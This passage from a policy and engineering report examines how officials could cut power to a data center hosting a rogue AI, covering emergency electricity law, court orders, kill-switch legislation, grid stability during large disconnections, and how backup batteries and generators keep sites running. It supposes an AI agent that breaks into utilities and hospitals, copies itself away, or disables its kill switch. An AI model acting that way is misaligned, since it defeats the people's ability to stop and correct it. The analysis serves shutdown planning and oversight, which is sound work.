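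| Power | Who orders | On what ground | How fast | Effect on a site's own generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | US energy secretary | War or an electricity emergency | One to three days after a request, in two cases from summer 2026 | Can make them run |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | Cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that threatens the grid | No hearing required | Unclear |
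| Texas SB 6 (2025) | Texas grid operator, through the local utility | Electricity shortage | Possibly minutes, once the shortage is severe enough | Can make them run as an alternative to using less power |
| PJM's proposed curtailment rules (2026) | Grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region | Electricity shortage | Not in force: regulators rejected them | Would not have turned them off |
| US court order | A judge | Imminent harm and a legal claim | Hours to weeks | Can make the operator turn them off |
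| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Government ministers | Serious threat to human welfare, the environment or security | Potentially the same day | Could ban their use |
| Japan's Electricity Business Act | Industry minister | Electricity shortage | Nearly four months in 2011 | None |

#### Section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the federal government's most-used emergency power over electricity, lets the energy secretary act without notice or a hearing. Its wording covers "temporary connections" and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, but does not mention disconnecting a customer.

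A government lawyer could still argue that the law allows an order to cut off an AI's power. The law lists several causes of an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of fuel, and then adds "other causes", which might include a rogue AI. The lawyer could also argue that an order to deliver electricity to some customers implies withholding it from others. However, the listed causes all concern the supply of electricity, and a rogue AI in a well-supplied data center doesn't create a shortage.

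Courts have recently become less willing to accept generous readings of emergency powers. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers designed for war and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old coal plants. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected one of the resulting orders. The judges found that the department had defined an emergency so loosely that federal officials could step in often, without any basis in the law (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Stopping a dangerous AI is a better reason to use these powers than saving a coal plant, but it is even further from what the law is about.

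#### The 2026 orders to data centers

The Department of Energy has already used section 202(c) to issue orders covering data centers' own equipment. During a winter storm in January 2026, it issued such orders to the Texas grid operator ERCOT, the utility Duke Energy, and others. It has since used this authority repeatedly in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia.

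On May 17, 2026, with hot weather on the way, PJM asked for permission to require data centers with backup generators to use them. According to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, PJM hoped this would help it avoid rolling blackouts, in which a grid operator cuts off one area after another. The energy secretary agreed. The order (Department of Energy, 2026) directed PJM and the backup generators to comply, and allowed PJM to call on the companies that own the transmission and local distribution lines.

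Another order followed during a heat wave at the start of July. PJM applied on June 27, and the secretary signed on June 30. The Department of Energy's notice of the order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), describes the measure as a last resort for use just before or during a level 3 energy emergency, when a grid operator is cutting off ordinary customers or about to do so. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reported that the order covered standby generators, directly connected generation and batteries. The order was meant to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning, according to Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026).

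PJM had forecast a peak of about 162,860 MW for July 2. Conditions that evening nearly forced it to use the backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's record (2026) of PJM's request for three more days. PJM applied again on July 13, and the secretary approved a new order the next day, according to another Department of Energy notice (2026).

The department used the measure again in the fall. *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced an order to prevent blackouts. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that large customers might have to switch to backup power. In November, the department issued another emergency order for the region, announced in *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026).

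These orders make one part of a power cut look easier than the Brown paper's conclusion might suggest. A chain of command already runs from the energy secretary through PJM and the local utilities to individual data centers, and officials can use it within a day if the paperwork is ready.

But the orders disconnect a site from the grid without shutting it down. Section 202(c) even makes it easier for the site to keep running on its generators, because it protects an operator from penalties if obeying the order means breaking pollution rules. To stop an AI, the secretary would have to order the site to keep its generators off, and a power to require generation doesn't obviously include a power to forbid it.

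#### Section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The president first has to declare a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the most important parts of the electricity system. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it.

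Section 215A of the Federal Power Act fits a rogue AI better than section 202(c) does, if the AI is attacking the grid. It covers malicious acts that use electronic communication to disrupt the devices or networks on which grid reliability depends, and an imminent danger of such an act is enough. In the colocation example, the agent has broken into several utilities. The president could argue that it might use that access to cause blackouts, and the energy secretary could then order that the building it is attacking from be disconnected.

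The order might cover the generators too, because section 215A applies to "users" of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators, and a large data center on the transmission grid is arguably a user. A lawyer for the data center would argue that the secretary may act only to protect the grid, and that a disconnected site running on diesel no longer depends on it. The government could answer that the site can still attack utilities over the internet. No one can be sure how a judge would rule, or whether an AI's conduct counts as a malicious act when no human intended it.

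If the agent had stayed away from utilities and broken only into hospitals, section 215A would not apply at all.

### Texas, PJM and the states

American states regulate the sale of electricity to ordinary customers, including most data centers, so they might seem better placed to disconnect one. Texas has gone furthest with Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which became law in June 2025 and applies mainly to customers that draw at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 must have the arrangements and any equipment needed for the utility to cut their load when the state's grid operator is already shedding load to save the rest of the system. In an energy emergency, the grid operator can also require large customers with backup generators to run them or use less power.

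SB 6 therefore provides a tested way to disconnect a large data center at short notice, which a power cut would need. But the trigger is a shortage of electricity, so the law doesn't provide a legal reason to disconnect an AI. It also leaves out many important sites, because the disconnection requirement doesn't cover older data centers and a colocation building like the one in the Brown example could easily fall below the 75 MW threshold.

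Texas law also allows the governor to commandeer private property in a declared disaster, with compensation, and its definition of a disaster includes a cybersecurity event. A governor could use this power to take control of a data center, including its generators. That seems to weaken the claim that state officials have no quick and lawful option, at least in Texas. But the law requires a threat of widespread or severe damage, and a governor would have to accept that the attack was serious enough and that the building was the right one. Colgan and colleagues might fairly say that nobody should count on such an untested authority.

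Utilities have a narrower power under state rules, which typically let them disconnect a customer without notice if there is a dangerous condition on the premises. These rules are mainly about faulty wiring and similar hazards, so a utility that relied on them to stop a computer program would take a considerable legal risk.

According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), PJM proposed changing its ordinary rules so that new data centers could join the grid without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be the first to lose power when electricity ran short. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against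 customers who did not have matching new generation.

According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), FERC's decision leaves the question largely to the states. The PJM region includes 13 states and Washington, DC, so an authority that wanted a uniform rule for disconnecting data centers there might have to persuade 14 governments. The energy secretary, by contrast, was issuing emergency orders for the whole region within days of the decision. Federal officials can evidently override the usual division of powers in a shortage, but not routinely.

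In November, PJM and other grid operators sent FERC new proposals for large customers. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes PJM's proposal as a single one-year review of requests from large customers and power plants, while other operators focused on flexible loads, customers who bring their own capacity, and costs. These proposals give PJM no new reason to disconnect a site that is already running.

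### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if companies don't act voluntarily, and see grid disconnection as a weak backstop at best. A judge has a large advantage over an energy official, because electricity law covers only the supply of electricity, while a court can order a data center operator to stop particular machines, however they get their power. The order could forbid the operator to start the generators or could name only one tenant's racks. It would make step 4 of the ladder, otherwise a request, mandatory.

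American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours of a request. Under federal rules, a judge may do this without hearing the other side if the evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. A judge may also approve, by telephone, an investigator's request for a warrant to seize computers used in a crime.

A useful precedent is the Justice Department's 2011 action against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal financial information. A federal court let the government replace the criminals' control servers and send infected machines a command to stop the malicious program. The judge did not need a special law on malicious software. But the government had human defendants, even though it didn't know their names, and it knew which servers to seize.

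A rogue agent may have no human accomplice. In the Brown example, the firm has itself been deceived, and the colocation operator has only rented out space. The government would have to argue that the firm is responsible for its agent, or find some other legal claim, before it could ask a judge for an order.

If there is a valid case, a court can also compel outsiders to help under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI with a device that recorded dialed numbers, partly because the company was a closely regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The same is true of an electric utility, so a judge could probably order one to open a breaker in support of a valid warrant or injunction.

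A company that resists can cause a long delay, however. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, and the two sides were still arguing nearly six weeks later, when the FBI got into the phone by other means and withdrew its request. The colocation agent had been breaking into organizations for only several weeks before anyone noticed. Another six weeks would give it time to copy itself elsewhere. Heatmap News, drawing on the white paper's account of slow court proceedings, treats this as the main danger.

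Judges might treat an AI attacking hospitals as more urgent than a locked phone, and most companies would rather not defend the AI. Still, a government that wants to rely on the courts should decide beforehand which laws it would use, which judge it would approach and what evidence it would bring, because preparing these during the attack could take longer than getting the order.

### Britain and Japan

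British ministers have a much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications or energy supplies, so the Act could cover an AI that attacks hospitals but not the grid.

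The monarch normally makes the regulations by order on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them directly if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban specified activities and authorize the confiscation or destruction of property. That should be enough to disconnect a data center, forbid the use of its generators and take away the computers.

Parliament limited the power in other ways. Ministers must show that the measures are urgent and proportionate, and that ordinary law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act. In the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers asked Parliament to pass a separate law instead. So Britain has a lawful way to stop an AI by cutting its power, but it has hardly any experience of using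 emergency regulations under the Act.

Japan has used the more common kind of legal power, under its Electricity Business Act, which lets the government limit how much electricity large customers use during a shortage. After the earthquake and nuclear accident of March 2011, the industry minister ordered customers with contracts of 500 kW or more in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak use by 15 percent from the previous summer's level, starting on July 1. This shows that a government can restrict thousands of large customers at once, but these customers had weeks to prepare and could run their own generators to make up the difference.

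### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress want companies to prepare in advance a way to shut down rogue AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu and others introduced in July 2026, would require this. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes until the system stopped, rather than use a physical switch. This belongs mainly to steps 2 and 3 of the Brown ladder, well before anyone calls a utility.

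The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents it as part of a wider set of proposals that includes deadlines for reporting AI incidents. In the most serious cases, a federal department would have 48 hours to notify Congress.

Critics say the switch would itself be dangerous. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, begins with an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its human controllers out of its servers. It treats this scenario as science fiction and argues that embedding a kill switch in AI systems would cause the disaster that the bill's supporters fear. If one command can stop every copy of a widely used model, a hacker or hostile government that gains control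 of it can do the same, including to the copies that hospitals and emergency services rely on. An AI might also learn how the mechanism works and disable it.

Lieu defends the bill by arguing that AI systems have already escaped their controls, so going without safeguards is the greater danger. His office also says that such laws would still let companies develop useful products while making the companies accountable to users. That answers the complaint about innovation better than the one about security. The design DW describes partly addresses the security complaint, because several separate processes are harder to hijack than a single master command. Companies could also require two people to approve a shutdown, though this would make it slower.

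Whether the Act would help with an agent like the one in the Brown example depends on which company has to provide the switch. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm that does control it believes nothing is wrong. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision. Even if a company's shutdown procedure works in a drill, someone outside the company may need the authority to start it, and a way to stop the machines if it fails.

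## Disconnecting a very large load without destabilizing the grid

Someone with the authority to order a power cut still needs a grid operator who can carry it out without blacking out other customers. Disconnecting a single site safely is one of the easier parts of the task. In July 2026 the eastern grid of North America accidentally lost about three times as much load as the largest AI data center can draw, and operators rebalanced it within nine minutes. Cutting off many large sites at once would be much riskier, especially if they are close together.

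### Opening the breakers

A utility can usually disconnect a large data center without cutting power to its neighbors, by opening the breakers that separate the site from the rest of the network. Large data centers rarely share a line with their neighbors the way houses on a street do. A site that takes power at transmission voltage usually has its own substation, or shares one with a few other data centers. The transmission grid around it is a mesh in which power can reach most places by more than one route, so the neighbors' supply doesn't depend on the branch that feeds the site.

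If a site has more than one incoming line, the operator has to open them all at about the same time. Otherwise, the site may automatically move its load to a line that is still live. Some lines pass through a data center's substation and continue elsewhere. The operator leaves such a line in service and opens only the breakers on the branch into the site.

Before a planned disconnection, engineers remove the load from a computer model of the grid and check that no line will carry too much power and that nearby voltages will stay within limits. Operators can then adjust power plants and voltage equipment. When they are ready, someone in the control room sends the command to disconnect over SCADA, the system operators use to read meters and work switches remotely. The breakers open within about a tenth of a second, and the meter on each line to the load should then read zero.

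A crew can then open the disconnect switches, which leave a visible gap in the circuit, and padlock them so that nobody can restore power remotely. If the remote control fails, the crew can open the breakers by hand, though that takes at least as long as the drive to the substation. The crew can't assume that the line is dead once the breakers are open, because generators at the site may push current back into it. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that one data center repeatedly fed current into a broken line in the July 2026 accident.

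### Why frequency and voltage rise

A grid stores hardly any energy in its wires, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. When a large load disconnects, the plants briefly produce too much. The surplus energy speeds up their generators, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Controls on the generators detect the change and reduce the flow of steam, gas or water. The frequency stops rising within seconds and settles slightly above 60 Hz. Control centers then lower the output of selected plants over the next few minutes to bring it back to normal.

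A simple formula estimates how far the frequency will move:

change in frequency = lost load / frequency response

A grid's frequency response is the amount of power it adds or removes for a given change in frequency. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, includes in this figure both the generators' reaction and the natural reaction of customers' equipment, which also helps steady the frequency. A larger grid has a larger response, so the same loss changes its frequency less.

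NERC's *2025 Frequency Bias Settings* (2025) gives two totals for the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids. The higher total is the sum of the bias settings, the numbers that grid operators enter into their control systems to work out how much of an imbalance is theirs to correct. The lower total is the minimum response that the interconnection must provide.

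| Figure for the frequency response | MW per 0.1 Hz | Rise if 1 GW disappears | Rise if 3.8 GW disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the bias settings | 4,714 | 0.02 Hz | 0.08 Hz |
| Minimum obligation | 923 | 0.11 Hz | 0.41 Hz |

The grid's actual response should lie somewhere between these two figures, neither of which is a measurement of it. Even the worst result in the table is below 60.5 Hz. Up to that level, NERC's standards generally forbid protective equipment in the east from disconnecting a power plant. At the higher figure, reaching that level would take a sudden loss of nearly 24 GW of load. Texas has a separate, much smaller grid, where losing 1 GW of load would move the frequency considerably further.

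Disconnecting a single large site is more likely to cause trouble with local voltage than with frequency, which the whole interconnection shares. Voltage drops along a power line, and it drops more when the line is heavily loaded. Utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. When a large load disconnects, the drop shrinks at once but the capacitors keep raising the voltage, so the voltage near the site climbs until an operator or automatic relay switches them off. High voltage can damage equipment and trigger protective systems that disconnect other customers.

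### Cutting in stages

An operator could avoid most of the shock by reducing the load gradually. At 50 MW a minute, a 1 GW site would take 20 minutes to reach zero. Each minute's reduction would raise the frequency by only about a thousandth of a hertz, even if no control center reacted. A 3.8 GW reduction at the same rate would take 76 minutes.

A breaker is either open or closed, so opening a single breaker can't reduce the load gradually. The site's staff can do so by slowing the computers, if they cooperate. Otherwise, the operator can disconnect the site in stages if the utility has separate breakers for the different buildings. With ten buildings of 100 MW each, opening one breaker every two minutes reduces the load by an average of 50 MW per minute.

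Grid operators already arrange large reductions in demand with some notice. During the heat wave at the start of July 2026, PJM (2026) asked some customers to use less electricity, giving them between 30 minutes and two hours to respond. It expected reductions of about 6,113 MW on July 2 and 5,037 MW on July 3, both larger than the accidental loss later that month. But those customers had agreed in advance to cut their use when asked, and the reductions relieved the grid because PJM was short of power.

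In an AI emergency, disconnecting the load in stages leaves the system running for another 20 minutes, and it may notice what is happening. In the Eastern Interconnection, there seems little reason to accept that delay for a 1 GW site, because an immediate cut should move the frequency by only a few hundredths of a hertz. The operators can manage the voltage by preparing capacitors and generators beforehand, without telling the site. Staging makes more sense for a cooperative shutdown or for disconnecting many sites at once.

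### Two accidents in Northern Virginia

Two accidents in Northern Virginia were close to experiments in disconnecting several gigawatts of data centers, which no authority has done deliberately as a test.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line in less than a tenth of a second. Automatic controls then tried switching it back on, because many short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves. Since this one was permanent, the three attempts from each end of the line resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Each briefly reduced the area's voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

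The data centers' batteries are designed to cover dips like these, and many systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But systems at some sites also counted the dips, and with a typical setting, three within a minute move the site to backup power until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Operators had not expected this because they had planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of so much load. They switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

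A similar event in February 2025 also involved about 1,500 MW. The July 2026 accident was more than twice as large, and the largest PJM has experienced. Dominion Energy, the local utility, traced it to a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line. Badly tightened bolts apparently caused a connection to overheat, and at 7:56 a.m. on July 22 a wire pulled free from the sleeve that held it. The protective equipment again worked as designed, and the controls again tried to switch the line back on.

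In Wharton's timeline, the first large loss, 2,970 MW, came 24 seconds after the line first opened. The voltage rose with that load gone, and according to PJM, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of data centers to disconnect about a minute later. Henry's earlier estimate of roughly 3,000 MW matches the first loss. The two losses total 4,069 MW, slightly more than PJM's figure of 3,800 MW. Dominion describes its findings as preliminary.

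Within half a minute, surplus power increased the flow from PJM to neighboring grids by about 3,200 MW. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. PJM ordered power plants to reduce their output. By 8:00, automatic relays and operators had switched off several capacitor banks and switched on two reactors to lower the voltage. Nearby power plants also helped hold the voltage down.

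| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Effect on voltage | Up to 7 percent above normal | High enough to drive off a second group of data centers |
| Recovery | Frequency back to 60 Hz in about 4 minutes | Power imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes; NERC allows 30 |
| Return of the data centers | Hours for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

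These measurements also provide a rough check on the formula, rough because the table lists peak frequencies and the formula predicts the frequency after it settles. If the frequency was exactly 60 Hz beforehand, the peaks imply a response of about 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz in 2024 and 4,100 in 2026. Both figures are much closer to the sum of the bias settings than to the minimum obligation. A sudden 1 GW cut in load in similar conditions would therefore raise the frequency by 0.02 to 0.03 Hz.

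### From an accident to a deliberate cut

The accidents are good evidence that the Eastern Interconnection can survive the sudden disconnection of any AI data center now operating. Even New Carlisle, including its cooling, would draw less power than the load that disconnected in 2024. In some ways a deliberate cut would be easier to handle, since it wouldn't start with a broken line and repeated short circuits, and operators could prepare for it.

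However, the second wave in 2026 suggests that, in bad conditions, disconnecting one data center in Northern Virginia could push up the voltage nearby and cause others that have nothing to do with the AI to disconnect too. Their computers would normally keep running on backup power, but the grid operator would lose much more load than intended.

Conditions on July 22 were also fairly favorable. PJM was supplying about 100,000 MW that morning, so many power plants were running and able to reduce their output. On a mild spring night, fewer would be running, and voltages on lightly loaded lines are often already high. The lost load was also spread over many sites in two counties, whereas a single site of the same size would concentrate the effect at one point on the network. Microsoft's Fairwater project, at 2,260 MW not counting cooling, will come closer to that than any site does today.

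The accidents provide little evidence about whether an authority could get the same result by giving an order, because no utility employee opened a breaker to disconnect the data centers. NERC found that the customers' own protective systems disconnected all of the load in the 2024 accident, and the sites disconnected themselves again in 2026. So neither event tested whether operators have an accurate list of a site's incoming lines, whether the remote switches work, or whether anyone would obey an order. In both cases the computers had switched to their own power, whereas an emergency cut is supposed to stop them.

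PJM's descriptions of the 2026 event differ in tone. Soon afterward, it reported that the event had no significant effect on the grid's reliability. In November, when asking for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote of "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The two are compatible, because operators handled this event but the next could be larger. PJM already supplies about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

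Disconnecting all of them at once would go far beyond anything seen in the accidents. At the higher figure in the table, losing 10 GW at once would raise the frequency by about 0.2 Hz, which the eastern grid could probably withstand. Losing 40 GW would raise it by about 0.85 Hz, well past 60.5 Hz, where power plants may start to disconnect. Local voltage problems and overloaded lines would probably cause serious trouble before the frequency rose that far. An authority that wanted to stop AI computation across a whole region would have to do it in stages, and at 50 MW a minute, even today's 10 GW would take more than three hours. A faster rate is surely possible if the sites are far apart, but someone would have to study it in advance.

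In its review of the 2024 accident, NERC warned that large loads could cause new problems if they all reconnected at once, because power plants would have to raise their output just as quickly. It advised operators to agree on reconnection rates with large customers.

### NERC's alert

On May 4, 2026, before the larger accident, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centers and other computing loads. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports only three such alerts in NERC's 58-year history. NERC issued the alert because loads were dropping and swinging within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

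The alert went to the companies that plan and run the transmission grid. In an earlier survey, NERC had found that most of them lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions, from better computer models to fault recorders at data centers. Companies had to report their progress on these actions by August 3, but NERC could not penalize them for taking none of them.

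Although NERC wrote the alert to keep the grid stable, three of the actions would also help with a deliberate disconnection:

- Before a new site starts up, the transmission owner should test its breakers, switching and SCADA connections, and draw up diagrams that show who is responsible for which equipment.
- Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions by voice, SCADA or other means to prevent emergencies.
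- Planners should ask each site what it will be used for, including AI training and inference, and collect details of its backup systems and on-site generation.

The last of these would partly fill the gap in utility records, which don't show what the electricity is used for. But the customer would supply the answers, and a site could change its use later. NERC wants a new review when a site switches to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

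### Staying connected, and letting go on command

The accidents led regulators to focus on ride-through, a load's ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers in the July 2026 accident, "They should not disconnect from the grid." In September, PJM's head of system operations, David Souder, called the pattern "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

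On July 16, six days before the accident, the federal grid regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, along with rules for registering the companies responsible for those loads. Registration matters because NERC's standards don't currently apply to data centers. The industry approved the proposed standards in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM then sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

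NERC's first standards mainly cover connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. Minimum ride-through performance is left to later standards, which PJM expects in 2027. The draft registration rules that Wharton describes cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, up from the 20 MW and 60 kilovolts that NERC had earlier proposed. The higher thresholds exclude many smaller sites. A site just below 50 MW could still run roughly 30,000 H100 chips and their cooling, so a good deal of AI computation would remain outside the rules.

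PJM's proposal goes further on ride-through and would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected during routine disturbances in voltage and frequency. PJM asked for the rule to take effect on January 16, 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. It believes the rule would have reduced the impact of the July accident. Rules on how fast a site may raise or lower its load are still to come.

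These ride-through rules are meant to keep data centers connected to the grid, but they don't prevent an operator from disconnecting one in an emergency. They govern how a site reacts to a disturbance, and an open breaker disconnects the site whatever its settings are. Better ride-through would also make a selective cut safer, because the operator could disconnect one data center without causing others nearby to disconnect too, if they can tolerate a brief rise in voltage.

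The conflict is worse if the authority relies on the site to disconnect itself or to reduce its load in stages. The site's control system then has to distinguish an order from a disturbance and give the order priority. Owners may also install larger batteries to meet the ride-through rules, and those batteries would keep the computers running longer after a cut. So any rule that requires data centers to stay connected should include an explicit exception for lawful orders, and operators should test how a site responds to both orders and disturbances before it opens.

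At a FERC conference in October, Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, said that PJM works with companies it knows will follow an operating instruction and needs the same from data centers. PJM is testing ways for data centers to use less power by slowing or postponing some computing jobs (PJM, 2026). The purpose is to cope with electricity shortages, but the communication channel used to request these reductions could also carry an order to stop.

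A system that can disconnect and reconnect many gigawatts also creates a new risk, because anyone who gained control of it could seriously damage the grid. PJM listed coordinated, malicious acts among the threats to reliability. Utilities could limit the risk by giving each site its own controls and keeping crews who can operate the breakers by hand, though both measures would slow a large cut.

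## Outlasting batteries, generators and on-site power plants

After a utility opens the breakers at a substation, most data centers can keep computing on their own power, often for a day or more. Some new AI training halls, however, have no backup for their chips and would stop immediately, while a few large sites generate most or all of their own power. Each of these supplies can be cut off by someone, but usually not by the utility.

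### The first minute

The UPS takes over within milliseconds, so the chips keep working. Meanwhile, a controller detects the outage and automatically starts the diesel engines, which reach full speed in roughly ten seconds. The controls then synchronize the generators and transfer the load to them in blocks, including the cooling system. Within about a minute, the generators are powering the site and recharging the batteries.

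Suppose a site draws 300 MW and, for simplicity, its batteries can carry all of it for five minutes. They have to hold

300 MW × 5/60 hours = 25 MWh

If the engines don't start, the site goes dark when that runs out. If they do, a full day of running takes

300 MW × 24 hours = 7,200 MWh

At 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, generating about 7 million kilowatt-hours takes about 500,000 gallons of diesel. The diesel provides 288 times as much energy as the batteries, so keeping the generators from starting matters most to an authority that wants a shutdown.

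### How long the diesel lasts

Data centers commonly store one or two days of backup fuel. The developer AVAIO Digital is seeking a permit for 50 backup engines of 3 MW each at a data center in Rankin County, Mississippi. Each engine can empty its 5,600-gallon tank in about 27 hours (Harress, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, 2026). A 300 MW site would need 100 such engines, with tanks holding 560,000 gallons in total, plus spares.

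Operators usually have contracts with fuel suppliers for deliveries during a long outage. A road tanker carries around 8,000 gallons, so our 300 MW site would need about 63 deliveries a day, or one every 23 minutes. Police could stop the trucks at the gate without much difficulty. Blocking fuel deliveries is therefore a second lever, but it takes effect only when the tanks run dry.

Air-quality permits are much less help. The draft permit for the Rankin County site would limit each engine to 100 hours a year for maintenance but set no limit for emergencies, which it doesn't clearly define. An operator would surely argue that losing grid power is an emergency, even if the government caused the loss.

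A case in Virginia suggests that regulators might have to accept long generator runs. In July 2026 the main power supply failed at Vantage VA2, a data center in Sterling, and its diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours. A neighbor who left home because of the noise and fumes complained to the state. The head of Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental agency, replied that it had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" (Williams 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). For permit applications received since July 1, the agency requires better exhaust controls on data center diesel generators, but these controls don't reduce how long the generators can run.

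The engines may fail first. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an infrastructure-risk firm's analysis of power at AI sites, notes that a standby rating assumes limited hours of use while the normal supply is interrupted. Some standby engines would probably break down if they ran for several weeks. Spare engines and mechanics can make up for many breakdowns, so an authority could not predict when the site would stop.

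These running times assume that the site keeps working at full power. If it turned off 99 percent of its load, the remaining 3 MW could still run and cool about 1,700 AI chips, or 23 racks. The same 25 MWh of batteries would then last over eight hours, and 500,000 gallons of diesel would last about 100 days. Actual running times would be shorter, because each battery bank serves its own part of the building and engines waste more fuel at low load. A training run that needs the whole site would stop, but a finished model that fits in a few racks could still run for weeks, so an authority that wants to stop it can't just wait for the fuel to run out.

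### Training halls without backup

Microsoft built one of the largest AI sites in the world, its Fairwater data center near Atlanta, without backup power for the AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the local grid is reliable enough for the site to do without on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies and duplicate power feeds "for the GPU fleet". All four buildings were operating by June 2026 and could draw an estimated 636 MW for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026).

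The company expects the site to have power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. That is a small loss for a training run, and runs often stop for other reasons. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, nearly all from ordinary hardware and software faults. Occam Edge notes that automatic recovery still kept the chips training more than 90 percent of the time. Hundreds of megawatts of generators would therefore be expensive and prevent very little extra delay.

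If the utility opened the breakers at Fairwater Atlanta, the chips should stop almost at once. The site has some energy storage to smooth out swings in its load, which might keep them running briefly, but Microsoft hasn't published the storage's size. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) goes further than Microsoft's statement and describes a site with no fuel tanks or battery room. Microsoft's statement covers only the AI chips, so the drives and network equipment may well have backup.

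For this kind of hall, the grid connection is nearly the off switch that people imagine. It is unclear how many other halls like this exist. An inspector can get a first indication from outside by looking for generators, since a conventional data center typically has dozens of diesel units lined up along one side. But the owner could add generators later, so the authority would have to check again before relying on a power cut.

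### Sites that make their own power

Other developers have gone the opposite way and are building power plants for their data centers. Their main reason is the wait for a grid connection, which can be seven years in Northern Virginia. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the energy-data company Cleanview, counted 59 American sites that plan such behind-the-meter generation, with a total capacity of about 90 GW. That is more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country, but very little of it was running in mid-2026:

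| Stage of the power plant | Sites | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

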